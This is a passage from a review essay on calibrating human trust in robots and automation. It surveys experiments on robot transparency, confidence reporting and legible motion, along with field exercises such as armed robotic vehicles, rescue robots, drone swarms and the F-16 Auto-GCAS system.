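The article describes a third squad-robot experiment, led by Julia Wright, in which participants watched simulated teams of soldiers and a robot cross a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot occasionally misunderstood an event and did the wrong thing. It always explained its actions, the reasons for them and the outcome it expected. In some trials, it also showed the logic behind its decisions.

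People who saw the robot make an error trusted it less than people who saw none, and rated it less reliable, even when it showed its logic. Their ratings of its reliability slowly recovered if it made no more errors, but they stayed less confident in those ratings until the end. Showing more of the logic increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

An error is evidence about a robot, so a lasting drop in trust does not mean that transparency failed. A good explanation could help people work out where the error matters. If the robot's display shows that it mistook a shadow for a hole, people should trust it less in strong sunlight and about as much as before in other conditions. Researchers cannot tell from an overall trust rating whether people made that distinction. Every version of the robot in the experiment also explained itself to some extent, so there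 was no comparison with a robot that gave no explanation.

### Accepting a wrong recommendation

Operators who see a robot's reasons might check its decisions more carefully. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested this in two experiments on complacency, meaning accepting an automated system's proposals without checking them properly. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. A software agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, which participants accepted or rejected. Some recommendations were wrong, so the researchers could count how often people accepted those. Different groups saw different amounts of the agent's reasoning.

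In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not the alternative. Access to the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, but when the agent added information that made the situation more ambiguous, complacency increased, performance fell and trust matched the agent's competence less well. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Access to the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. The ambiguous information again seemed to encourage complacency, and people who received it decided faster.

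People may have used the agent's reasons as a substitute for knowing about the other route, which would help explain these results. Someone who can already see the hazards on both routes can check a recommendation directly. In the field, a better picture of the terrain would serve the same purpose, and one of the operators in the Brisbane missions asked for this. It is less clear why ambiguous information made people check less. Perhaps they could not tell what it implied and left the decision to the agent. Wright and colleagues note that an operator may also accept a recommendation while aware that they know too little to overrule it, which is not complacency in the usual sense.

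### Explanations that help people overrule a robot

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested explanations that software generated from a simulated robot's calculations. Each participant went on three missions to search eight buildings in a town. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and meant starting the search again.

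One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen. Some participants heard only the robot's verdict. Others also learned its confidence (for example, 78 percent) or what each sensor had detected. The table gives the averages for the 140 people whose data the researchers analysed.

| | Verdict only | With confidence level | With sensor observations |
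|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty robot: trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Faulty robot: correct decisions (%) | 71.9 | 91.9 | 87.0 |
| Faulty robot: successful missions (%) | 52.2 | 97.1 | 93.7 |
| Faultless robot: trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Faultless robot: correct decisions (%) | 93.4 | 87.8 | 93.0 |

The faulty robot was wrong about one time in six, so anyone who always followed it would have decided correctly about 83 percent of the time. People who heard only its verdict did worse, presumably because they doubted it without knowing when it was wrong. People who also heard its confidence level decided correctly 92 percent of the time, so they must have overruled it mostly when it was wrong. Explanations made no significant difference with the faultless robot.

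The explanations look much worse if judged by trust ratings alone. Among people who heard only the verdict, the faultless robot scored 2.1 points higher than the faulty one. Among those who heard confidence levels, the gap was only 0.03 points, even though they made better decisions. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. If so, the participants were rating the robot and its warnings together, and a robot that warns people when it is unsure deserves more reliance than one with the same camera that doesn't.

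The warnings worked partly because only the camera was faulty, so the other sensors sometimes contradicted it and lowered the robot's confidence in its mistaken verdicts. Without those sensors, the robot could have been wrong and highly confident. People who heard confidence levels also felt they understood how the robot made decisions, although they could not have learned from a percentage that the camera was at fault.

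### Robots that assess their own proficiency

Operators often need to know how well a robot is likely to perform before they send it out. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had a simulated ground vehicle state its confidence before each task. Their software simulated the task 100 times and turned the results into one of five statements, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. The 155 participants could let the robot drive, drive it themselves or abort the task. Craters ended a task at once, and debris threw the robot off course when it was driving itself. For some participants, the robot made about half its moves at random, and for some, the confidence statements were random.

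Teams failed significantly less often with statements based on the simulations than with no statements, although they also aborted more tasks. Their ratings of the robot's reliability and capability did not rise significantly. This is a good result, because a self-assessment should make people rely more on the robot for some tasks and less for others, without necessarily changing their overall trust. The robot's driving affected the ratings much more. They were at least one standard deviation higher when it drove well.

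The researchers measured reliance by subtracting the person's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total number of moves. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the score is 0.5. Scores generally rose with the robot's stated confidence, but people tended to follow its statements of confidence whether or not they were accurate. People had little other information at the start, because the unexplored parts of their map were dark.

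The software had computed in advance how to drive through each layout of craters and debris. A robot entering a collapsed mine would have no map of the ground ahead, so its self-assessment would depend on guesses. Conlon and colleagues also warn that a self-assessment given before a long task can quickly go out of date.

### Showing the situations that matter most

A statement of confidence does not show what a robot will do in a difficult situation. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposed showing people how a robot acts in its critical states, the situations in which its choice of action matters most. The paper's learned driving program estimates a value, Q(s, a), for taking action a in state s. A state is critical if the value of the best action exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold.

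For example, a robot on flat ground might have four possible moves with values of 0.90, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.87. The best is only 0.01 above the average, so the choice hardly matters. At the edge of a drop, one move might have a value of 0.90 and the other three 0.10 each. The best is now 0.60 above the average, so anyone deciding whether to trust the robot should see which move it makes.

In the main experiment, 60 people learned about two programs that steered a simulated car on a highway. One program had trained for longer than the other, but they crashed at similar rates, averaging one crash every 700 steps and one every 640. An observer would need to see about 2,000 crashes by each program to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. But the less-trained program failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle.

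One group saw what each program did in ten of its critical states, while the other groups saw either a minute of driving or a random selection of states. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse program than from the better one. They were also less inclined to take over in general. Most of their questionnaire ratings favoured the better program, but not significantly.

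One weakness of the method is that the program's own estimates determine which states count as critical. If a self-driving car has not learned that red lights matter, its examples will not include a red light, and the viewer has to notice the omission. An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 72 people and the video game Pong, suggests that this is difficult. People clearly lost trust in a program that took a wrong action, but not in one whose examples left out an important kind of situation. Almost half of those who saw only correct examples still chose to take over in a similar critical situation.

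### Trust without better evidence

Explanations can also raise trust without helping people judge a robot. Wang and colleagues contrast their results with a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which an explanation helped maintain people's trust in an imperfect automated system. Participants received it before they used the system, so it could not help them recognise particular mistakes. Wang and colleagues call this sort of explanation an "excuse". An excuse can still correct undertrust if people would otherwise take one error to mean the system is useless. But it could increase trust just as much in a system that errs often.

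In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot guide 12 people along a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and ten were sighted but wore eye masks. A language model produced short spoken comments, such as a warning about a chair on the left. The researchers varied how often the robot spoke and whether its comments drew on its planned route as well as the obstacles it had detected.

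The robot used the same navigation system throughout, yet people's trust in it varied significantly with the comments. Trust also correlated strongly with satisfaction with the comments (0.949). Part of this correlation may come from the questionnaires, since the trust items also covered how the robot communicated. The experiment had no silent robot for comparison, so it cannot show how much trust the comments added.

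Some of the trust was probably unwarranted. The robot's comments sometimes described a turn that was not there, and the software did not detect walls or support beams, which some participants bumped into. Both blind or visually impaired participants nevertheless said that the robot's definite way of speaking made them trust it more. One was reassured that "it wasn't guessing", but a language model can produce confident-sounding comments even when the robot's sensors have missed a wall. At least one participant, however, was less satisfied with the comments after noticing that they did not match the robot's movements.

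*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested an obvious remedy for unwarranted trust, which is to tell people about a system's limitations. The study used AI that classifies pictures of skin lesions rather than a robot, but its 418 participants similarly had to judge a system whose work they could not check. Before they assessed 15 predictions, one group learned that slight changes to a picture, such as blurring or rotation, could greatly alter the result. This warning had only small and inconsistent effects on how closely people's judgments matched the system's performance. The match did not improve over the 15 cases either.

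The lack of improvement is not surprising, because participants saw more predictions but were never shown the correct diagnoses, so they did not find out which predictions were wrong. An operator who watches a robot fall gets much clearer feedback.

Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the cases people saw influenced their judgments more than the introduction did. That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. The set of cases explained 6.4 percent of the variation in trust ratings, and the introduction explained another 5.4 percent. For the distance between trust and the system's performance, the figures were 30.6 and 3.2 percent. But the system performed better on some sets than on others, so that distance would have varied between sets even if everyone had given the same rating.

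### How much detail to show

Tianzi Wang (2023), in *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, studied simulated wilderness searches in which people worked with software that modelled a lost person's behaviour and planned routes for drones. In the first of two studies, ratings of transparency rose as the display became more detailed, then fell at the highest level of detail, while trust rose at first and then levelled off. People made their most accurate but slowest decisions with the most detailed display, so the best level of detail may depend on how quickly a search team has to act.

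Wang suggests that people may see any reasonable disclosure as a sign of goodwill, which could explain why a little information was enough to build trust. In the second study, however, the most detailed display received the highest ratings for both transparency and trust, so it is hard to say in general how much detail is too much. Another display adjusted its detail to the user's current trust, and built trust about as fast as the most detailed one. That would be an advantage only if the software deserved the trust, because the same adjustments might work just as well for software that sent the drones to the wrong place.

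Giving participants more information did not always increase their workload. It had no significant effect on workload in the first squad-robot experiment, and the most detailed display in Wang's first study led to an intermediate workload. In the guide-robot experiment, sighted participants found the most frequent comments excessive, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded.

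The effect of transparency on trust and performance is hard to state as a single figure. Ventura and colleagues cite a large survey which found that methods for calibrating trust and measuring calibration vary widely, often making results difficult to compare. They conclude from earlier research on explained AI that explanations can increase trust without reliably improving decisions. The experiments on robots are more encouraging when the information helps people decide whether to follow or overrule the robot.

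### Motion that reveals a goal

A robot can also show what it is about to do by the way it moves. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, proposed mathematical models of both properties, and Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give them in full. They assume that an observer expects a robot to reach its goal efficiently. Let C be the cost of a path, for example its length. Then:

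Predictability = exp(−C)

An observer who does not know the goal has to infer it from the path so far. Suppose the robot started at S and is now at Q, and let V(X, G) be the lowest possible cost of getting from X to goal G. The probability that the robot is heading for G is proportional to:

P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

Here P(G) is the probability the observer gave to that goal at the start. Legibility is the average probability of the robot's actual goal, G*, over the whole movement, with a weight f(t) that is larger for earlier moments:

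Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

For example, suppose a robot could be heading for either of two tunnel entrances. Both are 24 metres ahead of it, one 7 metres to the left and the other 7 metres to the right, so each is 25 metres away in a straight line. The robot is going to the one on the right. It could drive straight there, or it could first drive 7 metres to the right and then 24 metres forward. If the observer considers both entrances equally likely at first, and each metre adds 1 to the cost, the formula gives these probabilities for the right-hand entrance:

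| Distance travelled | Straight route | Detour to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 metres | 65% | 87% |
| 7 metres | 81% | 98% |
| 14 metres | 99% | 99% |

The detour reveals the goal sooner, so it is more legible. But it is 6 metres longer, which makes its predictability score about 400 times lower.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the formulas on 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a robot arm or a human arm. People identified the goal sooner and more accurately from the movements designed to be legible, though the effect was small. The movements designed to be predictable matched people's expectations better for the dot and the human arm, but not for the robot arm. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to reach for the object, each described a different movement. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over another object, and another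 did not expect it to be flexible enough to reach straight ahead. The formula can be right about how people reason and still predict the wrong movement if it uses the wrong cost function.

Exaggerating a robot's motion to make its goal clearer helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that when a robot departed too far from the expected path, people became less confident that they knew its goal, so they limited how unpredictable a path could be.

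Pagliarani and colleagues propose estimating people's expectations from the movements they demonstrate, correct or allow to continue, instead of assuming a cost function. This would suit robots that people expect to move in different ways. However, an operator who supervises several robots may let a movement continue only because he was looking at another robot.

For an operator with a map, a marker on the robot's destination would usually be clearer than an exaggerated turn. Legible motion is more useful to people near the robot who have no display. Clear intentions are not a sign of competence, since a robot can clearly signal that it is about to take an unsafe route.

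### A proven record and knowledge of the process

There is a good case that an operator needs only a robot's proven record. In the experiment on self-assessment, the robot's driving affected trust far more than its statements did. Explanations did not improve decisions about a robot that was always right, and they take time to read. People may not want them, either. Wright and colleagues describe an experiment by Fong and colleagues in which people guiding a robot could ask about its status and progress, but none did. Their behaviour suggested that they could infer the robot's state from its performance. If a robot has crossed the same kind of rubble hundreds of times, an operator can reasonably send it across again without knowing how it chooses its steps, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

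A robot's record is much less helpful when conditions change, and an operator then needs some knowledge of how the robot works. The two driving programs had almost the same crash rate but could handle different situations, so someone who knew only their records could not have predicted which would do worse on a road full of simple hazards. Watching a robot perform can also leave people with false beliefs about it. When Fong and colleagues asked participants why they had not questioned the robot, the answers revealed misconceptions about how it worked.

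Knowing how a robot works helps the operator only if that knowledge comes from information that changes when the robot is about to fail. Suppose a robot fails in 10 percent of tasks on new ground, and warns before 80 percent of its failures and 10 percent of its successes. The chance of failure is then 47 percent after a warning and about 2 percent without one. If the robot warns at random, the chance is 10 percent either way, however convincing the warnings sound.

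An operator can learn which warnings are useful by comparing them with what happens next. A robot's explanations therefore need a proven record too, and they can become less reliable when conditions change. For example, warnings that were accurate in tunnels may not be in an open field.

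## Field exercises with soldiers and rescue workers

Most participants in the transparency experiments worked with simulated robots and would never need a robot in their jobs. Soldiers and rescue workers in field exercises use real robots on work they know well, and the robots often break down. Few of these exercises measure how competent the robots are, so the exercises are better evidence of how professionals use autonomy than of whether they trust it the right amount.

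### Soldiers with armed robotic vehicles

*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 exercise in which soldiers from a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, tested armed robotic combat vehicles that they could drive remotely or let drive themselves. Eight soldiers served as operators and gunners for the robotic vehicles, which they controlled from inside modified armoured vehicles crewed by four others. The crews trained first in simulation and then on the real vehicles.

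Four robotic-vehicle crews each took part in seven live-fire gunnery engagements. A crew needed 70 of 100 points to qualify in an engagement. The crews qualified in 23 of 28 engagements, and one inexperienced crew had four of the five failures because it was slow to identify and hit its targets.

The soldiers also rated the robotic vehicles from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral score.

| Average rating of the vehicle | Operators | Gunners |
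|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous capability | 1.43 | 2.00 |

These averages are possible only with at least seven ratings from operators and six from gunners, so some of the eight soldiers must have answered more than once or in both roles. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, robotic-vehicle operators rated their trust in the cameras and other systems that showed them their surroundings at 25.9 on average. The other three crew groups averaged between 43 and 52.

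Brewer and colleagues report that the soldiers chose to do many tasks manually and were slow to take up the technology, even after substantial training, so the good gunnery scores partly reflect the soldiers' own skill. Nobody scored the vehicles' autonomous driving separately. The scores therefore do not show that the soldiers trusted the robots too little, and the low ratings may have been about right.

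Brewer and colleagues suggest that the soldiers held back because the technology was new to them and still early in development. In reviews after the exercise, the soldiers raised concerns about safety and reliability. The researchers think that a lack of transparency when systems failed may have worsened these concerns. They also mention technical faults and a limit on the vehicles' speed in autonomous mode. The speed limit could have discouraged use without affecting trust, since a soldier in a hurry may drive manually even if he is sure the vehicle would get there by itself.

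The gunners gave the vehicles' autonomous driving a low rating although they did not use it. Brewer and colleagues suspect that the operators influenced the gunners. If so, one person's bad experience can lower a whole crew's trust, and a survey of the crew would count the same experience several times.

The researchers also analysed what crew members said to each other in four of the gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up about 4 percent of the conversation in the lowest-scoring run and 6 to 8 percent in the others. Brewer and colleagues hope such patterns could improve measures of trust. With only four runs, though, the difference may be due to chance, or crews who saw more targets may simply have talked about them more.

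### Rescue robots in a smoky tunnel

Researchers on the European project NIFTi tested rescue robots with the people who might use them. Kruijff (2012), in *How Could We Model Cohesiveness in Team Social Fabric in Human-Robot Teams*, describes the project's first exercises. In January 2011, first responders in Dortmund drove a robot by remote control around a mock tunnel accident. They showed more signs of stress when the robot entered smoke, but still formed a fairly accurate picture of the scene.

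In December 2011, the team moved to an Italian fire service training site with a ground robot that could navigate by itself. Seven people took turns operating it in a real tunnel containing crashed cars, a truck, debris and artificial smoke. Each worked from a remote command post, alongside a mission commander who also handled the drone's video. The search took about 45 minutes of a four-hour session that included instruction and a debriefing.

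Whenever something was unclear to the operators, they took more control. They switched from waypoints to small movement commands, and sometimes drove the robot directly. Kruijff concludes that operators need to see whether the robot is doing anything, what it is doing and why, and whether it has registered reaching its goal. Otherwise, he argues, they will go back to manual control no matter how capable the robot is.

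The robot could report to the operator what it had observed, whether it could carry out a command and when it was starting. This feedback was evidently not enough, perhaps because operators also needed to know what was happening when the robot paused or changed direction after starting.

Kruijff wrote his account while the researchers were still analysing their data. He does not report how often operators took over, and the exercise did not compare displays that gave more or less information about the robot. He also attributes some of the operators' frustration to technical failures. These are hard to separate from opaque behaviour, because a robot that has lost track of its position is both failing and difficult to understand. Better information might have led some operators to take over sooner.

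*Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response* describes plans by EASIER, an Austrian project, to measure trust and mental workload in experienced rescue operators, but the project's user studies in 2022 and 2023 had different participants. The project reports that the first study had 39 participants, mostly students of psychology and software engineering, and that the second had about 40, who controlled a simulated robot in an indoor disaster.

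*Impact of Robot Related User Pre-experience on Cognitive Load, Trust, Trustworthiness* (Frering, Koenczoel and colleagues, 2023) reports that people with more experience of robots, video games and gamepads found a robot's virtual reality interface less demanding, but rated the system as less trustworthy and were less satisfied with it. The researchers assume that experienced users expect more. If so, firefighters who are used to reliable remote-controlled robots might be harder to please than newcomers. These findings do not show how trust changes as people gain experience of one particular robot.

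### Operators who helped build their robots

At the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, many operators were developers who knew their robots thoroughly. Twenty-three teams used mainly humanoid robots to do up to eight tasks, such as opening a door, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall. DARPA restricted communications, which should have favoured robots that could do more by themselves.

Boston Engineering, which DARPA chose to lead an independent study of the operators, found little correlation between autonomy and performance. Successful teams used very different amounts of autonomy, and every robot needed some help from its operator. An operator who uses less autonomy is therefore not always wasting the robot's abilities.

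Checking the robot's plan did seem to help. Some operators watched a simulation of a movement before telling the robot to carry it out. Among highly trained teams, those that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. One team put cameras at its robot's knees so the operator could compare each footstep with the plan. Of the teams using an Atlas, a two-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, it was the only one whose robot did not fall. Better teams may simply have been more likely to build such tools, but the tools let operators find errors without deciding in advance how far to trust the robot.

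The developers knew their robots well but predicted their scores less accurately than outsiders using a formula. Before the event, the teams predicted their own scores, and 45 percent of the predictions were correct. Boston Engineering's formula predicted 71 percent of scores to within one point, and the company gives 31 percent as the figure for random guesses. The same margin probably applies to all three figures, because random guesses from 0 to 8 would fall within one point of the true score about 31 percent of the time. Boston Engineering does not say whether the teams mostly predicted too high or too low, so this could be overtrust, undertrust or a mixture.

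### One commander and hundreds of vehicles

DARPA's OFFSET programme developed swarms of small drones and ground robots to scout several city blocks for infantry. The swarms had far more vehicles than an operator could watch individually. *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) describes how one team's commander wore a virtual reality headset and looked down on a model of the site. At the final exercise, in November 2021, one commander controlled up to 226 vehicles, some of them simulated.

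The commander could request a building search with two clicks. Software called the dispatcher then selected nearby vehicles with enough battery power and the right cameras. This worked well early in a mission, when most vehicles were following a plan the team had prepared. Later, as faults accumulated, the commander often had to direct vehicles one at a time.

Some vehicles failed without reporting a fault. The dispatcher still treated them as available, but the commander could tell from their earlier behaviour that something was wrong, so he preferred to pick vehicles he knew were working. Well-calibrated trust should vary in this way between vehicles and change during the mission. His choices also meant less use of automation, so he might have appeared to lack trust if it had been measured by a simple count of interventions.

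Sometimes a vehicle seemed to ignore an order because it was finishing a higher-priority task. The developers let the commander point at a vehicle to see its task queue, so the commander could tell when an order was just waiting its turn. They also put warning icons above vehicles whose data indicated certain faults. Walker and colleagues conclude that designers should probably start with controls for single vehicles and add swarm-level commands as the automation improves.

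Handling so many vehicles did not seem to overload the commanders. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) estimated the workload of the team's two commanders every five seconds, mainly from their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Only 3.2 percent of the 12,181 estimates were in the overload range, or about half an hour out of 17 hours.

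That figure may be too low. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a model's average for visual workload, which does not rise when the commander is searching a crowded display. Other people also prepared the vehicles for launch, changed batteries and watched for accidents. The other OFFSET team divided its work among five roles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), and its commander planned the mission without directly commanding the swarm.

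Adams and colleagues asked the commanders about workload, stress and fatigue during missions, but not about trust. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years. Their results therefore show what experts can manage, but are little evidence of how a soldier new to the swarm would cope.

### Why people leave autonomy unused

The exercises differ widely in how much experience the operators had and in what they did with the autonomy.

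| Exercise | Experience with the system | Use of autonomy | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisbane search missions | At least two years, about 100 runs | High, with little manual driving | Both operators reported more trust |
| Combat vehicles | Simulator and field training before the exercise | Many tasks done manually | Slow to take up the technology |
| Tunnel search | Part of a four-hour session | Fell when something was unclear | Less autonomy during the search |
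| OFFSET swarm | Four years on the project | High at first, lower late in missions | More vehicles at work by the final exercise |

Commanders issued an average of 147 commands per shift in the final exercise, up from 33 in an earlier one (last row), but this increase is not clear evidence of greater trust. Walker and colleagues attribute it to improvements in the interface. The total also includes commands to single vehicles, so it can rise when the automation is working badly.

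When professionals do not use autonomy, the reason could be that they are unfamiliar with the robot, that the technology is immature, or that the robot's behaviour is hard to understand. People who are only unfamiliar with a robot need practice. If the technology is immature, its developers need to improve it, and urging people to use it in the meantime would encourage overtrust. If a robot behaves well but looks as if it is failing, operators need a better display.

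Unfamiliarity probably mattered for the soldiers and for the operators in the tunnel, who had little time to learn what was normal. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the swarm commanders still fell back on single vehicles after four years. Time spent with a robot may also be the wrong measure of familiarity. The Brisbane operators had used their robots for years and were still surprised by how the robots behaved when left alone. A soldier who spends a week driving a robot manually will learn a lot about its tracks and cameras but little about how it behaves on its own.

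The evidence for immature technology as a cause is stronger. During a single swarm mission, the commander took more control as faults accumulated, although his experience and display stayed the same. Part of the reason was that later tasks, such as dealing with a hazard in a doorway, needed precise commands to single vehicles. But he also hand-picked vehicles to avoid faulty ones, which was clearly a response to unreliability.

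Opaque behaviour is hardest to isolate because it tends to accompany faults. The clearest example of opaque behaviour without a fault is the swarm vehicle that was waiting as intended, where the commander needed only to see its queue. In the tunnel and combat vehicle exercises, nobody recorded how often people took over from a robot that was working properly. Researchers could find out by checking each takeover against the robot's logs and marking whether there was a fault, whether the display showed it and whether the operator had seen that behaviour before.

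### Watching robots as training

If operators rarely see what a robot does when left alone, training could show them. One of the CSIRO operators in Brisbane recommended this for newcomers. It could be cheap, because a trainee can replay a recorded mission with the map and camera images the original operator had, without putting a robot at risk.

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a broader plan for before, during and after a mission. Before a mission, team members fill in a survey about their trust in the robots. They then learn how the robots make decisions, what the robots can do and where they may fail. Webb and Hunt leave open whether this should happen hours, days or weeks in advance. The team also agrees on rules for when a person should take more control. For example, a slow rover might map an empty building by itself, but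 an unreliable drone near civilians would need closer supervision.

During the mission, software estimates trust from signs such as how often people intervene, how readily they delegate tasks and how close they stay to a robot. If trust is too low for the task, the robot might explain itself or apologise, or a person might take over part of its work. If trust is too high, a teammate or the robot could warn people of the robot's limits. Afterwards, the team uses the logs to consider whether different actions would have worked better.

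The plan is an outline, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole. It proposes, as one signal, how closely a person's movements match a robot's, which correlated with changes in trust in an experiment with 22 people. That signal is useless for an operator in a command post. Interventions are available there, but software could easily mistake good judgment for distrust and try to correct it, as the swarm commander's choice of working vehicles shows.

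Webb and Hunt aim for trust that is "good enough" for the team to do its task, which they call satisficing. This differs from calibrated trust, because a team may trust a drone enough to send it near civilians when the drone is not competent to fly there. Their plan also allows for lowering trust, which could prevent this, but only if the software soundly estimates both the drone's competence and the team's trust. Without such estimates, the safest part of the plan is the option to give a person more control, because it does not require changing how much anyone trusts the robot.

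Showing trainees only successes would probably lead them to overtrust the robot. Suppose a robot completes 70 percent of its missions and an instructor shows ten successful ones. By the Beta rule, a trainee who began with no opinion and takes these missions as typical should put the next mission's chance of success at 92 percent. Ten missions chosen at random would include about three failures and give an estimate of 67 percent. A trainee who knows that the instructor left out the failures could still learn how the robot behaves when it succeeds, but would learn almost nothing about how often it succeeds.

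Showing trainees only selected successes could also lead to undertrust later. Trust can drop sharply when a robot fails after a good start, so a trainee who first sees it fail on a real mission might stop using it even where it is still reliable. Starting with a string of failures has risks too, because early errors can do lasting harm to trust. An instructor could begin with a few ordinary missions, tell trainees how often the robot succeeds on each kind of ground, and then show failures from the places where it does badly.

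The most useful recordings may be those in which a robot appears stuck. The instructor could pause the recording, ask the trainee whether to intervene, and then show what happened. The robots in the recordings should recover about as often as they do in the field. If eight out of ten stationary robots move again within a minute, the trainee learns to wait a minute and then check on any robot that still hasn't moved.

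## Aircraft and vehicles in regular use

Most field exercises end before anyone gets used to the robots. Fighter pilots and commuters use the same automation for months or years, which gives them time to learn how it behaves and to get careless with it. They also have advantages over operators of search robots, because each person supervises only one machine, often on familiar routes, and can learn from what happens to the many other people who use the same model.

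### An automatic pull-up for fighter pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. It is designed for cases where the aircraft works properly but the pilot is disoriented or has passed out under high acceleration. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the software continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with stored terrain data. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

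Pilots can switch off the Air Force's collision avoidance system, so it helps only those who trust it enough to leave it on. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' aims in order of priority: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and avoid collisions. Earlier systems only sounded warnings, which were prone to false alarms and could not help an unconscious pilot.

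To find out when an automatic pull-up would annoy people, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up at the limit of their own comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The results gave engineers a window for the automatic pull-up. It starts when a pilot would no longer consider a pull-up premature and ends when even the hardest pull-up would only just clear the ground. For example, if pilots normally pull up with at least two seconds to spare, a system that waits until one second is left will rarely interrupt an attentive pilot.

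In interviews, 15 test pilots gave the lack of false alarms as the main reason for their trust. They also mentioned the system's reliability, the familiar manoeuvre, and two arrow shapes on the display, called chevrons, that move toward each other as a collision gets closer. The chevrons let pilots anticipate a pull-up.

The test pilots could judge Auto-GCAS by a long record. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. If every pull-up counts as an independent trial, the failure rate is below 0.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. If each flight counts as one trial instead, the upper bound is about 3 percent. Accounts of Auto-GCAS often cite a figure of 98 percent, which is the share of past accidents that the designers meant the system to prevent, not a measure of its performance in service.

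### Three years of pilots' opinions

The Air Force brought Auto-GCAS into its F-16 fleet in September 2014 (Lachance, 2015, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*). Researchers then tracked ordinary F-16 pilots' opinions of it. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) covers the first year of interviews, and *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises all three years.

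| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Varied widely, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Knowledge of the system | Little, with much confusion | Growing | Good, and part of the training curriculum |

In an interview with Giardina in *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, Lyons said that pilots did not much like the idea at first. In the first year, some units flew with the system off. Pilots' trust at that stage was related to their general beliefs about whether automation works perfectly, as one would expect when people have little experience of a machine to go on.

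By the third year nearly all the pilots trusted Auto-GCAS, although about two thirds had never experienced an activation. Most of that group must have based their trust on training and on what had happened to other people. Even a pilot who distrusted the system and kept it switched off could hear that it had saved a colleague.

The best-known save happened in May 2016. A trainee with the call sign Ocho lost consciousness during a practice manoeuvre while his instructor, in another F-16, radioed him to recover. Ocho woke, saw the ground approaching fast and began to pull up, but Auto-GCAS had already started its recovery. Lyons calls this save and its video the tipping point for trust in the second year.

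When automation pulls an aircraft out of a dive while the pilot is unconscious, the save is unusually good evidence because there is little doubt that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. In contrast, when an operator takes over from a search robot, nobody finds out what the robot would have done alone. Unwanted activations are almost as informative as saves, since the pilots know that they had seen the ground and were about to pull up themselves.

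If a pilot thinks it equally likely that the system prevents 98 percent of such crashes or only 50 percent, one save should raise the probability he gives the higher figure from 50 to 66 percent. Four saves, the total in August 2016, should raise it to 94 percent if there had been no failures. This assumes that he would hear about a failure as readily as a save, which is plausible because a fighter crash is conspicuous. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, gives a later total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved.

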